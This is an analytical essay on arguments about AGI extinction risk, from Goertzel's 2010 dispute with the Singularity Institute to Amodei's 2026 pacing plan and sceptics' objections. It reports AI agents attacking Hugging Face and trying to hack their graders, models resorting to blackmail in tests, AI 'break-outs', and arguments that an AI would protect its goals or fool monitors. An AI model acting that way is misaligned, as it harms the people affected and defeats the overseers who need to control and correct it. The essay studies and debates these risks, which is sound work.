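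The difficulty Goertzel knew most about was computing power. He had sketched GOLEM, a design for an AI that might keep its original goals while repeatedly rewriting itself. He thought GOLEM was a possible path to a provably safe AGI, but it would use far too much computation to be practical. He strongly suspected, based on neuroscience and his own design work, that an AGI running on realistic hardware would need "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". Some people accused him of ignoring safety, but he claimed that GOLEM was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

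Even if Goertzel was right that nobody can prove a practical AGI is safe, it doesn't follow that building one is all right. As a LessWrong reader argued, failing to find a course of action that is "knowably good" does not make it good to pursue one that isn't. Someone replied that a plan with a chance of success may still beat a plan with no chance. The counterargument was that the target is so small that, without a proof, the chance is near zero.

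This last step relies on the premises Goertzel rejected, so his doubts about proof give him no independent defence. If those premises are true, the impossibility of proof is a reason never to build AGI, and if they are false, a developer may not need a proof. His doubts are a bigger problem for the Institute's own programme, because requiring proof of safety first amounts to a permanent ban if no proof can exist.

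Another reader rejected the choice between proof and hope, writing that there is a continuous range between them. This reader argued that nobody had ever managed a formal proof for anything nearly as complex as an AGI, and that the proof would be as likely to contain bugs as the program. But the reader also thought it "definitely not good" that AI researchers at the time seemed to publish everything and take no precautions. This position is close to how engineers treat most dangerous machines, and it would require more caution than Goertzel was offering but less than the Institute wanted.

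One commenter also drew a comparison with ordinary software. New programs nearly always have bugs in the parts nobody has tested, so an untested self-improving AGI will probably have bugs in the "not killing us all" parts. Programmers usually run a program and fix what goes wrong, but running an AI that might take off is the dangerous step. A sceptic found it strange to suppose that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test environment able to hold it. That objection was reasonable in 2010, but it looks weaker after the break-outs of 2026.

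### "Almost sure" and "non-zero"

Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about this in writing between January and March 2012. Goertzel said the post still expressed his basic opinion, and he described an incident that explains some of his irritation.

In 2010 Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. By Goertzel's account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI not built on an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being friendly. He said this was irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He recalled that she then fell back on saying that there was at least a "non-zero risk", and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

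Goertzel was paraphrasing from memory, and Muehlhauser sympathized only on the condition that the paraphrase was accurate. But Goertzel said he had had much the same argument over many years with half a dozen people connected with the Institute, including Yudkowsky.

If that is what happened, Goertzel had good reason to complain. The speaker makes the probability claim to an audience but, when somebody objects, defends only the possibility claim, which Goertzel had never disputed. A "non-zero" risk also doesn't justify much caution, since nearly everything carries one. A careful advocate could have retreated to a risk of 5% or 10%, which would have been much harder for Goertzel to dismiss.

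Goertzel's point about random minds was also good. He proposed giving an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like way of thinking, though with a stronger tendency to choose its actions rationally. People would then raise it with care and bring it into society. We can learn very little about a mind made this way from statistics about all possible minds, just as we can learn little about whether a particular factory can produce a working car from the vast number of possible arrangements of metal and rubber.

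The Institute's better argument was that value is fragile. People will certainly try to build a friendly mind, but they may fail, and even a small error may be fatal. The disagreement is therefore about how accurately developers can build the mind they intend and how much error we could survive, and arguments about random minds don't help answer either question.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a brilliant mind could have an idiotic goal. Goertzel's example was an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. His working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, so this AI could be extremely intelligent. Yet the goal struck him as stupid, and "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals, and that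 he didn't know what harmony with the Cosmos meant. Goertzel had called his reaction an "intuitive feeling". This admission was awkward for him, since his main complaint about the Institute was that it relied on intuition.

They also disagreed about AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will tend to develop basic drives, such as a drive to improve themselves, because these help with almost any goal. Muehlhauser was inclined to accept the argument. Goertzel thought it worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, and he doubted that the future would look like that. He could imagine a network of minds with less individuality than human minds. His objection seems weak, because even an AI with no competitors would achieve its goals more easily if it were more capable.

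Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things publicly: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition without one. He didn't insist on mathematics, and would have accepted something like the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on the Singularity, which he found rather dull but precise. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 post but had not produced it. Goertzel suspected that anyone who tried to write one would find "huge holes".

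Muehlhauser conceded this point almost completely. "I have the same complaint," he wrote. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one, but said he would argue for whatever he believed after working through it. Several people have since published fuller versions of the argument.

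His admission shows that Goertzel's complaint was fair in 2012, but the Scary Idea could still be true, since people can have good reasons that they have failed to organize. In 2010, some LessWrong readers had found the complaint odd because the argument Goertzel reconstructed was exactly the one they had been reading for years. But when another reader asked for a single link to a well-structured version, the nearest candidate was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, and someone who looked through it couldn't find much like the argument Goertzel wanted.

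Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that he would stop and do something else if anyone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity. But if it were only his intuition against someone else's, he said, he would probably follow his own, since he was "a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy".

### Did Nick Bostrom agree with him?

Part of Goertzel's case in 2010 was that other well-informed people had heard the Institute's arguments and were not persuaded. He named the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had done much to make existential risk an academic subject.

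LessWrong readers challenged Goertzel's claim about Bostrom, and one asked for a reference. Another cited Bostrom's paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which warns against building a superintelligence that isn't friendly. But someone pointed out that this didn't settle the matter, because Goertzel urged caution too. Readers needed to know whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would *probably* end the human race if they went ahead without a theory of Friendliness. The passages they quoted did not answer that, so Goertzel's claim was unsupported but not refuted.

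Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known books on the dangers of AI. By 2025 Goertzel was calling it an "influential anti-AGI work" and saying that every idea in it had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writings. Goertzel could no longer count Bostrom as an ally, though none of this shows what Bostrom believed in 2010.

### The answer to Yudkowsky and Soares

When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in the autumn of 2025, Goertzel replied with an essay that he said had largely the same upshot as his old post. He grants that we can't be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but his central complaint is still that Yudkowsky leaps from this uncertainty to "everybody dies". He repeats that nobody will pick a mind at random, and says people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and with the purpose of serving at least some humans.

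Goertzel has become much more confident that intelligence and good values go together. In 2010 he didn't know whether intelligence brings empathy. In 2025 he accepted that one could in theory combine any level of intelligence with any values, but said that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He argued that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals.

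A reader of the 2010 post had already given a good answer to this. Evolution produced both intelligence and empathy in social mammals, so the two may go together without either causing the other, and AI is not being developed through that process. The example of humans is also less comforting than Goertzel suggests, since we are the most intelligent animals and we keep billions of chickens in cages.

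Goertzel's other new evidence comes from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers can influence how these models behave through training, which he takes as a hint that machines can learn values. This is some evidence that they can, but it doesn't support his claim that intelligence shapes values. It may even count against that claim, because if a company can train equally capable models to be kind or cruel, intelligence doesn't determine which they become.

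He also puts more weight on who controls AGI. He thinks a system that thousands or millions of people help build and govern is less likely to end up with a narrow, destructive goal than one that belongs to a single company or army. His projects SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance aim for this kind of decentralized development. Open development fits badly with his old worry about "nasty humans", since it gives them easier access too. He would presumably answer that secretive, self-interested developers are worse, and he does say they are far more dangerous than ordinary people building open-source AGI together.

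Goertzel now expects human-level AGI around 2029, possibly a little sooner, though not from larger language models alone. He worries that automation will destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that the resulting terrorism and repression will be terrible conditions for raising an early AGI. In 2010 he thought the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and was glad that few did. Now that it has a large audience, he considers fear-mongering more dangerous than building AGI.

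Goertzel accuses the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but one of his readers pointed out in the comments that its warning covers only AGI built with something like present methods. In 2010, the warning was about AGI built without a proof of safety. Goertzel believes that language models lack the architecture needed for human-level AGI, and he is building a very different system, Hyperon, which he intends to be capable of self-understanding and moral agency. If Hyperon is different enough, the book's main claim may not apply to it. He would still have to show that his design is safer, and he says only that it makes a good outcome more likely.

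## The builders' defence: safety is learned by building, and others would build anyway

Since 2010 Goertzel has said that people will learn how to make AGI safe by building early versions and studying them. He has never claimed that he could prove his design safe in advance. Other builders have used the same argument, and many add that if they stopped, somebody else would go ahead.

These two defences are independent. Even if only one group were working on AGI, it might still have to learn about safety from working systems. And a rival about to finish an AGI will do so whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

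### Goertzel's four steps

Goertzel's 2010 post, in the full text from IEET, includes a plan:

1. Build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study how they behave, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Use the results to work out a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Decide together, as a species, what to do next.

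He left the last step open. People might go ahead with a superhuman AI, or pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong. Whatever they chose, they would know much more than anyone did in 2010.

Goertzel acknowledged that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will worry that one of the toddlers may take off during step 1. He answered that he didn't accept the Scary Idea. The plan's safety therefore depends on whether his guess about takeoff is right.

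He seems not to have noticed another problem. A few paragraphs later he wrote that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress", whatever he or anyone else did. If that is true, a pause is not really one of the options in step 4, because people would carry on even if the experiments showed that they ought to stop. He also admitted that "nasty people" might take the early systems and rush to build something superhuman. He said that people must guard against this, but did not say how.

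### Educating a machine

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, made a more radical version of the argument in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Goertzel thought experiments would help people design a safe AGI, whereas Wang thought nobody could make an AGI safe by design.

His reason comes from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system starts with the goals its designers give it, then derives new ones from its beliefs, which depend on its experience. The new goals needn't follow logically from the old ones and may conflict with them. For example, a robot told to keep a kitchen clean might notice that guests make a mess, and come to prioritize keeping guests out over keeping the kitchen clean. An identical robot in a house with fewer guests might never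 develop that goal.

Wang expected friendliness to be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He said a "safe AI" is impossible for the same reason that nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. People would learn how to bring up AGIs by interacting with baby AGIs, much as parents learn with children. He therefore thought Muehlhauser was wrong to ask for safety research to run ahead of capabilities research, because you can't work out how to educate a mind before you know how it works.

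Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI would change its instrumental goals, the things it wants as a means to something else. But he thought an advanced AGI would try to protect its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. His argument, taken from Bostrom, was that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them.

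The argument shows that an AGI would have a reason to keep its final goals, but not that it would succeed. People have the same reason, and their values drift anyway. If Wang's AGIs are as human-like as he expected, their goals may drift too. This doesn't make them any safer, though, because an AGI can be dangerous either by keeping a bad goal or by losing a good one.

Muehlhauser also denied that all safety research has to wait for baby AGIs. He pointed out that people are unsure what they want, which makes it hard to give an AGI the right instructions. Philosophers and computer scientists can work on that problem without an AGI.

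Wang had written that people could achieve higher safety only through more research on all the related topics. In his best reply, Muehlhauser pointed to the H5N1 bird flu virus that the virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered, and asked whether, on Wang's principle, mankind should vigorously research ways to make it even deadlier. He said he was not comparing the two fields in general and only wanted to understand why Wang rejected his advice.

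Wang did not mention the virus in his answer. He said that nobody currently had the evidence or the argument to ask other people to slow down their research for safety's sake. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow research down, whereas his original claim was that research makes us safer. The virus example shows why the original claim needs another premise, that the experiment probably won't cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A virologist can at least cite the laboratory's physical containment in support of that premise.

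The two men stopped on 20 April, when Wang said that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time.

### If an AGI is like a child

One reader who commented on the dialogue accepted Wang's comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wrote that we are terrible at educating children, who "routinely grow up to be awful people", and that an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans fairly predictable. Trying to raise one therefore sounded "deeply irresponsible", if not an immediate concern. The reader added that Wang had given a good reason not to spend more on AI safety, since there is no point in funding the impossible, but no reason to keep funding capabilities.

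Several people came to Wang's defence. One pointed out that children on average grow up to be average people, and rarely become Genghis Khan. Someone else asked how dangerous an average person would be with significantly superhuman power. Another thought that an AGI's teachers would have advantages no parent has, because they could monitor its thoughts, copy the pupils that turned out well, and raise them all in a controlled virtual world.

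These are real advantages, but monitoring a mind helps only if you understand what you see. A commenter elsewhere in the thread imagined monkeys who keep a man captive in a cave and make him produce better food and toys. They watch the entrance carefully but see no danger when he sits quietly at the back, building a machine gun out of spare parts.

The first reader's retort follows from Wang's own premises. If nobody can design a safe AGI, and education guarantees nothing, that is a reason for more caution.

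### Bacteria and people

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the learning argument to support slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or attack anybody in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

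Amodei is probably too hard on the 2023 proposal. Even if researchers could have learned little from the models, governments could have used the time to write laws, and he himself says that society needs more time for public deliberation.

But his argument shows that the need to learn justifies building systems only until they resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to be worth studying. After that, it justifies studying them. It never justifies building as fast as possible, and the argument works only if AI becomes informative some time before it becomes deadly.

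### Others would build it anyway

When Wang's critic mentioned defunding capabilities research, another reader asked, "You propose unilateral defunding?" and doubted that it would help. The critic retreated, saying that defunding was only an implication of the argument. Shane Legg had made a point similar to the reader's to Yudkowsky in 2008.

This defence works only if somebody else is able and willing to build the same thing at about the same time, and no more safely. Its most extreme supporters are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that develops virtual work environments and wants to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physics and economic incentives mean the course of civilization "has already been fixed", and that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it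 about.

As evidence, they point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They also argue that societies can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but that many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, despite efforts to stop them.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, compares this to Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who is damned, and complains that it leaves people "blameless" for what they choose to build. The Aztecs knew about the wheel, he points out, and put it on children's toys but not on carts. He also thinks the theory is impossible to refute, since its supporters can say that any technology people declined to develop wasn't decisive enough. And he wonders why a company that believes in inevitability needs to recruit. (The essay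 ends with an advertisement for software engineers.)

The recruiting jibe isn't quite fair, because Barnett and his colleagues say only that they can bring automation forward. But if people can hasten AGI, they can also delay it, which would give safety researchers more time. The aluminium story suggests that one inventor achieves little by stopping alone, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone agreed to stop.

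*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change rather than about the technology itself. That description fits this dispute well, since much of it concerns historical examples such as aluminium and Aztec toys.

### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds AI systems, and he regards these systems as more than ordinary tools. "What we are dealing with is a real and mysterious creature," he wrote in *Import AI 431* (2025).

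Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how people build it. Because several groups can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. It can publish safety methods that others copy, and its good practices can attract staff whom its rivals also want. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail".

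Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So his main defence is that Anthropic makes its rivals behave better. This is a stronger claim than replaceability, which requires only that a developer makes no difference. His evidence in that passage is his own experience of recruitment, which is hard for outsiders to check.

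He does use the replaceability argument about other countries. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 makes the same argument. The paper also claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. A larger lead gives democracies more time to spend on safety before anyone overtakes them.

Amodei also wants the benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Goertzel made the same point less solemnly in 2010, when he told people who wanted to avoid creating beneficial AGI that they were "killing my grandma".

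Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That condition is demanding, because the company could lack a safe method and still think one might exist. Hubinger has already said that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

### Each company's rivals

Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top", and he considers Anthropic's top "woefully inadequate". A commenter on *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that Anthropic's progress may push OpenAI to release models with less safety testing, because Anthropic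 is one of its two or three real competitors. This is plausible, though the commenter offers it as a guess.

Suppose only two companies were building AGI, and each said, truthfully, that it couldn't stop because the other would carry on. If both stopped, nobody would be building it. Coxon's complaint that Anthropic is locked in a race describes this trap from the inside. The argument that others would build anyway can excuse at most a refusal to stop alone, and a company that relies on it ought to be trying hard to arrange for everyone to slow down together.

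Amodei began doing that publicly in September 2026, the weekend after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
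2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately and had begun working with them by November. Evaluators make it possible to trust a promise to slow down, but the slowing itself depends on other people. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. In the meantime, he wants the companies to begin voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China. He is not asking for a halt, which he still called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November.

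Altman agreed about pacing and promised to let evaluators in too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Even so, it is harder for a company to argue that its rivals insist on racing when those rivals say they would like to slow down.

The governments were less helpful. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If both governments keep to these positions, American companies can go on saying that others would build AGI anyway, citing China instead of OpenAI.

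Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build. But he objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies to everyone benefits the leading company, but it might also be a good idea, which is a reason to have someone other than the leader write the rules.

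### Mechanize's answer to its critics

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) opens with the sentence "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The three, who founded Mechanize, think these critics have no case, and they treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard version of the critics' argument. They therefore deny, in effect, that they owe anyone a halt, though they never discuss one directly. They do not argue that a rival would be worse.

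Their main complaint is that the book's theory is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it. They say it makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems. If a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares can say it may only be playing a role. Barnett and his colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be plotting to poison the office, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

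The complaint has some force, but if we would expect friendly chatbots whether or not superintelligence will be lethal, they can't show that superintelligence will be safe either. S.K., a LessWrong reader who annotated the essay, adds that no existing model could survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity now would gain nothing. We trust the coworker because we have met many coworkers, but we have no such experience with superintelligence.

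Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including tests in which models resorted to blackmail and the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which they read as signs of alien drives. The Mechanize founders answer that such behaviour is all too human, since Hitler was a real person. That answer offers little reassurance because, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay observed, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too.

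The essay is stronger on whether humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill us and a time after, and argue that safety methods tested in the first period must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and his colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs will be like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that period, people can spot problems and fix them. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

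This is Goertzel's plan with commercial products instead of artificial toddlers. The Hugging Face attack, eight months after the essay, fits it quite well. The agents did something alarming, nobody was hurt, and the industry had a chance to learn. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded them, which resembles the "reward hacking" that the founders had listed among the most plausible risks. But a middle period helps only if people fix the faults faster than the systems grow more powerful, and Amodei wants to slow down because he fears people won't fix them fast enough.

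Throughout the essay, the founders argue against the claim that AI will kill everyone "with very high probability". Like Goertzel, they could be right to reject it and still be taking far too large a risk, and they give no estimate of their own. Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, thinks founding the company made sense given its founders' beliefs, including that AGI is relatively far off and that its problems will be remarkably easy to solve. He thinks those beliefs are wrong. The founders' criticisms of Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence do not show that those beliefs are true.

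## The objection that extinction talk is hype or a distraction

Coxon and Goertzel disagree about how dangerous AGI is, but both think the danger of extinction is worth arguing about. Some critics think even having that argument is a mistake. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Philip Ball writes that the real counter-argument to the warnings is about their framing, not their probabilities.

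These critics make four claims that people often conflate. They say that talk of extinction advertises AI, that it draws attention away from the harm AI does now, that it helps big companies get the rules they want, and that it rests on a muddled idea of intelligence. Only the last claim, if true, would be a reason to think extinction unlikely, because the first three could be true even if the danger is real.

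### Fear as advertising

A company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. When Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown, Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked whether they were hyping AI to attract more money. She left the question open. She suspected that the people who profit from AI would also profit from spending on AI safety, but conceded that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings.

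Ball has a subtler version of this objection. He thinks the technology industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". The idea that AI is dangerous flatters them, because it implies that only a special genius could have made AI.

The subtitle of Ball's article describes extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The story can't have started with the industry. In 2000, Minsky was describing an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings. None of these men was selling a chatbot. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, points out that people were theorizing about superintelligence long before 2017, when Google researchers published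 the paper behind today's language models.

Ball could reply that the industry made an old story famous, and he does say that it capitalized on a long history of tales about intelligent machines. But the story may have become famous for a simpler reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and that people then worried more because AI was moving faster.

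Resignations are also hard to explain as marketing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and he says executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press, whereas one would expect people using fear as marketing to exaggerate it in public. This is good evidence against the cynical theory that nobody at the companies means what they say, but not against Ball's view that they are sincere and deluded.

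The executives do sell the technology they warn about, though, and Anthropic in particular gains from its reputation for taking the danger seriously. Coxon says that reputation is why he moved there. These interests are a good reason to give little weight to an executive's word, but they don't justify ignoring the arguments, most of which came from people outside the companies.

One of the most quoted admissions is weak evidence for or against the charge of hype. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) notes that Anthropic conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include such warnings partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. The filing is a poor way to advertise, but a cautious lawyer might have included the warning whatever the company's scientists believed.

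Ball makes a stronger argument when he asks why journalists defer to these people. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and complains that reporters hardly examined the basis for what Coxon and Hubinger said because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Training language models doesn't qualify anybody to forecast human extinction. Yet when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god", instead of asking him how he knew.

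### Present harms

Lennard's main complaint is that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms already known, such as those from data centres and military AI. This complaint applies whether or not the executives believe what they say. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face explain the timing at least as well.

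Others had made the complaint for years. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that about a year later the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The article also objects that debates in rich countries overlook poorer ones, and mentions the misinformation wars Kenya went through even before language models.

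The complaint is right only if talk about extinction causes the neglect of present harms, not just if the talk and the harms both continue. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the argument into steps and questions several of them. Extra investment in AI, for instance, need not stop anyone from dealing with its harms. The paper also notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from present harms.

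### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

One part of the distraction claim is easy to test, because researchers can show people frightening stories about AI and then ask what worries them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people and published the results in PNAS as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

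The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

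Participants then rated both kinds of risk. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

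| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes are small increases, and only the rise in February is clearly more than chance after correcting for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The fall of 0.42 in May is the one result that supports the distraction claim. Its corrected p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the miss is too small to justify dismissing the result.

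The better reason to doubt the distraction effect seen in May is that it did not recur in June. The p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report for June implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range allows for a slight distraction, but not one as large as the May experiment suggested. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

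Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. The experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also leave out the decision about what to cover, which is where much of the distraction might happen. The researchers chose the headlines, but an editor with one front page may give it to extinction instead of a faulty benefits system. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, while a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on data centres.

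*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but says they leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Testing this would require counting hearings, grants and newspaper pages before and after a burst of warnings. In at least one case, that of the House of Lords, lawmakers heard the warnings and decided to concentrate on other things.

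### Rules that suit the large companies

TVW reports that some sceptics expect talk of doomsday to frighten governments into writing rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. For example, if a law required every developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a small competitor might go out of business.

It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," he said, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". If most people get their news and answers through AI, whoever controls a few dominant systems will greatly influence what they believe. Goertzel also fears centralized control, but he takes extinction more seriously than LeCun does.

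This could happen, but American policy up to the autumn of 2026 gives the theory little support. President Trump moved to limit state regulation of AI and chose a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, instead of a strict mandate for the whole industry. The Korea Times reports that AI executives at a White House meeting accepted voluntary controls and outside audits, and promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". So far the large companies have mostly avoided binding rules. A sceptic could still worry that the standards the leading companies write together at those meetings may become law that everyone else has to follow.

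The capture theory also explains executives' talk of extinction much better than it explains that of their harshest critics. Yudkowsky wants to ban the large training runs that only the richest companies can afford. If regulators adopted his plan, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose far more than a start-up with a few rented computers.

LeCun's worry is more useful as advice about how to regulate. For instance, a law could apply only to the most expensive training runs and exempt small developers.

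### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considered such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and wrote out his objections instead. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the scenario in which an AI uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips. Alexander answered on his blog, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

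Pinker first argues, in a passage Alexander quotes, that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They imagine it rising from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

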